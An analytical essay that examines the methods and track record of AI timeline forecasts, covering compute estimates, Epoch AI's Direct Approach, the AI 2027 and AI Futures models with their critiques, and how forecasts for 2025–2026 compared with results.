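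Estimates of training compute based on counting operations can agree closely with those based on the chips used and the training time. In 2018, OpenAI estimated AlexNet's compute at 470 million billion FLOP with the first method and 500 million billion with the second. For a 2016 project that searched for network designs, the two methods differed by 40%. OpenAI aimed for its estimates to be within a factor of 2 or 3 overall.

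These errors limit what a short test can show. Aschenbrenner puts GPT-4 at 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of about ±0.35 OOM. If a later model's compute is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, the growth between the two models is uncertain by about ±0.6 OOM, or ±0.3 OOM a year over two years. If the measured rate were 0.5 OOM a year, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The shortfalls in the audit, apart from Behemoth's, are smaller than this margin.

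The largest training runs may also be missing from the record, so the largest known run is a lower bound on the largest actual run. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's first reasoning models as impossible to estimate, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the leading companies' unpublished training runs has been limited since early 2025.

### Runs, companies and the world's chips

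Forecasters sometimes support a claim about one kind of compute with the growth rate of another. The rates differ considerably.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in leading language models' training runs | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 |
| World stock of AI chips | About 3 times | 2025 |
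| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |

Over five years, growth of 5 times a year gives a 3,125-fold increase, while growth of 2.5 times a year gives a 98-fold increase, a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who applies the sales growth rate to training runs, or the reverse, could be off by that much even with accurate data.

The gaps can't last, because a training run can't use more chips than its developer has, and a developer can't use more than the world has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4x a year from a 20% share while the world's grew 3x, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their growth would have to fall to the world's rate. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth from then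 on would require AI capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double every year.

A company's total compute is also an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how Epoch estimates OpenAI's total from the electric capacity of its data centres, the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year and the power each chip needs. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing its reported $16 billion cloud bill by likely rental prices gives a similar answer. Including the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers might add 25%.

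### Why GPT-5 was smaller than the trend

A company's largest training run doesn't always grow with its total compute, as OpenAI's GPT-5 shows. If OpenAI's runs had grown fivefold each year after GPT-4, GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

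One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' questions and run experiments. Few companies had enough chips in one place, and splitting a run between distant sites is less efficient.

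The other reason was that OpenAI could get comparable gains by training a smaller model to reason, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a much larger pretraining run. GPT-4.5 had been expensive, and You thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The cost advantage of reasoning training is temporary, because the compute spent on it has grown quickly and now costs nearly as much as pretraining. You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

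The trend in training runs overestimated GPT-5's training compute by a factor of at least 5. OpenAI's total compute still grew about fourfold in 2025, and a forecast of that total based on the previous year's growth would have been right.

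## Do newer timeline models have the same weaknesses?

Compute-based timeline forecasts need to estimate both how much compute companies will have and how much advanced AI will require. Cotra estimated the requirement from the brain. Since 2023, forecasters have tried to estimate it from measurements of AI systems instead, such as their prediction errors, the length of the tasks they complete and the revenue they earn.

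### Scaling laws in place of the brain

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast based on what it calls the Direct Approach, which *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* had presented as an alternative to biological anchors. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's errors to its size and training data. DeepMind researchers had fitted this one to about 400 training runs:

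excess loss = A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants fitted to the data. The excess loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token than a perfect predictor would.

Epoch AI's milestone is a model whose scientific writing an expert can't tell from a scientist's. Each token gives a perfect judge a little evidence about who wrote the text, and the excess loss is roughly the average amount. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9), so

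tokens a human judge needs ≈ 2.2 × slowdown ÷ excess loss

The slowdown is how many times more text a person needs than a perfect judge to tell machine text from human text. Epoch AI polled its own staff for the slowdown and for the length of text that has to pass as human. The 80% interval for the length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median slowdown was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

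The exponents in the scaling law magnify any error in these two guesses. Cutting the excess loss tenfold takes about 900 times as many parameters and 3,700 times as many training tokens, which raises training compute by 6.5 OOM because compute is proportional to the product of the two. If the two guesses are independent, they alone give the compute requirement an 80% interval of about 9 OOM either way, which is about as wide as the uncertainty in Cotra's anchors.

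Epoch AI regarded the result as a soft upper bound, so it moved the requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, which shrinks the interval to about 6 OOM either way. It also used distributions for the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms, as Hobbhahn had wanted Cotra to do. The published median was 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested a version with a median of 2033 by changing the two polled numbers.

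| Change | Median date |
|---|---|
| None (80% interval for the slowdown of 6.6 to 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Convincing text ten times as long | 2057 |

None of these settings is absurd, and nobody has measured the slowdown. The scaling law was also less reliable than it looked. Epoch AI researchers tried to reproduce it from DeepMind's published graph and found that the formula didn't fit the data well and that its stated precision would have required about 600,000 data points. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected law into another version of the forecast, the median moved from 2054 to 2044.

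### The curve in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and the forecaster Eli Lifland worked on the accompanying timelines model.

That model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extended METR's time horizon at 80% reliability from a starting value of 15 minutes. On one curve, the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. On the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the total time for n doublings was

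45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings the milestone needs. The table compares the two curves without the model's further speed-up from AI's help with research.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
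| 1 million years | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

Lifland set the requirement at 10 years and a co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, at 1.5 months. On the shrinking curve, this 80-fold disagreement changes the date by only eight months. The date depends mainly on which curve is used, and the data aren't enough to show which is right.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal focused a long critique on this. The model treated the 10% as a single value with no error bar, although it largely determined the date. titotal also fitted two other curves to METR's data about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months by then.

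AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data but defends the one in which each doubling takes less time than the last. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the curve must at some point exceed any exponential. This is a reasonable argument for an eventual upward bend, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling would be 10% shorter.

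titotal also found a bug in the way the model calculated AI's contribution to research, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. After all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The original distribution had made no allowance for mistakes in its own code.

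The scenario's date didn't come from the timelines model, however. In an interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that the date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that moving it by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team used the model mainly to explain its reasoning, so the model's bugs don't refute the date, and its simulations add little support for it.

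### A five-year shift from remodelling

The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), appeared that December. It forecasts when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster guesses what time horizon this requires, and the model converts that into the effective compute needed. It then simulates growth in compute, staff and experiments, along with AI's own contribution to research.

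With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on its shrinking curve. The new one predicted December 2031, and the AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI that automates only part of research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
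| New values for other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Most of the shift came from modelling rather than new evidence. All four changes moved the forecast in the same direction, which would happen one time in eight if they were independent. Cotra's errors in growth rates also shared a direction, but they made her forecast too late.

The required horizon was still a guess. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether one month would be enough or it would take 100 years. In April 2026 he cut his estimate from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change moves the forecast about six months earlier. The shape of the curve mattered more, because replacing the accelerating curve with a steady exponential moved his December 2025 forecast five years later, to 2034.

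### The coding speed-up calculation

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue to a level that seems to fit an automated coder. The other extrapolates coding speed-up, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The forecasters give this second method the most weight because they are less uncertain about what value the milestone requires.

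A simplified version of the speed-up method has three inputs. If U is the speed-up, the quantity that doubles at a steady rate is U − 1, the gain over working without AI:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) ÷ (U today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median values are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

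| Change to one input | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The most important input here is how much AI speeds up work today, and even that is hard to measure. METR's study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR considered this biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. Today's gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, could therefore be anywhere from 0.04 to 3, a 75-fold range.

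The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. It comes partly from a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months among Anthropic staff, but the first figure is a median for heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly out of deference to other researchers.

One reader made the more basic objection that speeding up people is different from replacing them. If programmers still had to do 5% of the work themselves, AI could speed them up almost 20-fold, but the work would stop without them. The forecast therefore assumes that the last few tasks will be automated on the same trend as the rest, and a missing factor could easily make that assumption wrong.

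### Three methods and one forecaster

With Kokotajlo's settings, estimates based on time horizons, speed-up and revenue gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results, and he took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence.

The agreement among the three dates is weaker evidence than it appears. If each date has a standard deviation of two years and the errors are independent, all three would fall within six months of one another only about 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, this rises to about 16%. Such close agreement is therefore a sign that the methods share errors, unless each one is far more precise than its inputs suggest.

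The three methods can share errors because they use the same projections of compute and the same simulation of research, and one person chose the settings for all of them. A company's good coding models also raise its measured time horizons, its programmers' speed and its revenue together. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up model before he chose his inputs for it.

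For his other check, Kokotajlo compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. If progress since publication ran at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. This method relies less on the simulation, but it scales a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write.

### How the medians moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both forecasters' past medians for artificial general intelligence, which it now defines as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table's last row applies the shift of roughly 1.5 years that the project reported in April 2026.

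| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's median moved four years later over seven months, then a year and a half earlier over three months. His stated uncertainty, which the median alone doesn't show, was wide enough for such moves. In December 2025, his 80% interval for an automated coder ran from 2027 to 2085.

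Lifland also adjusts the model's output for errors he can't identify. In April 2025, the more detailed version of the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he reported 2030 because the framework might be confused or missing something. He later wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment. In December 2025, he moved the new model's date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model didn't treat training data as a separate limit. By April 2026, new evidence had brought his median back to mid-2030, slightly earlier than the unadjusted output.

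Compared with his own later forecasts, his first adjustment therefore looks right and his second looks too late, though neither can be checked against the milestone itself yet. In August 2026 he again moved the date later to allow for unknown errors, but by less than he had for the 2025 scenario's model. Another forecaster at the project also moved the date later, because the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 seemed overconfident. This forecaster lowered it to 60% and lowered the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

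### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By August, their estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included.

The results for single measures vary a lot:

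- The scenario expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

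Some of the rise from 65% may come from a change in the grading. The August version dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which was the large miss on programming problems.

In a separate test, Epoch AI compared AI progress by the end of 2025 with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

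| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench), where 1 is a human expert | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
| Computer-use tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 73% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
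| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9 because of two errors of similar size. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already out of date, and the true figure was about $6.4 billion, 1.4 times as much. The forecast also implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4 in the year, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8, again 1.4 times as much.

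The benchmark forecasts were much closer, and people with short and long timelines did about equally well on them. Accuracy in forecasting next year's test scores is therefore little help in judging whose date for advanced AI is better. Epoch AI also notes that the research problems are much tidier than real AI research.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

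Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September, and that AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

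Todd's forecasts give a small test of calibration. Three of the five results fell within his intervals, and the other two were far above them. On FrontierMath, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

### Did models beat judgement?

Simple extrapolation did well when it used recent data. Todd attributes many of his early errors to placing his forecasts halfway between a slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed, and says he did better after correcting this. In the 2025 survey, many who underestimated the hacking scores had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending the trend in scores.

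Elaborate timeline models have had no comparable success. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, but its date came mainly from Kokotajlo's judgement. In December 2025 the new model gave a longer timeline than his intuition, which put an automated coder less than five years away. He mostly deferred to the model and lengthened his forecast, then shortened it again three months later because coding progress was faster. On this thin evidence, his judgement did at least as well as his model. But the model's assumptions were visible enough for titotal to find the bugs.

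The scores also come from one short period in which AI sped up. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on most of the questions, so dozens of results may amount to little more than one independent test. A slowdown in 2027 would favor forecasters who expected slower progress. Some future misses will be harder to count, because since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If regulation delayed an automated coder by five years, that delay wouldn't make their forecast wrong.
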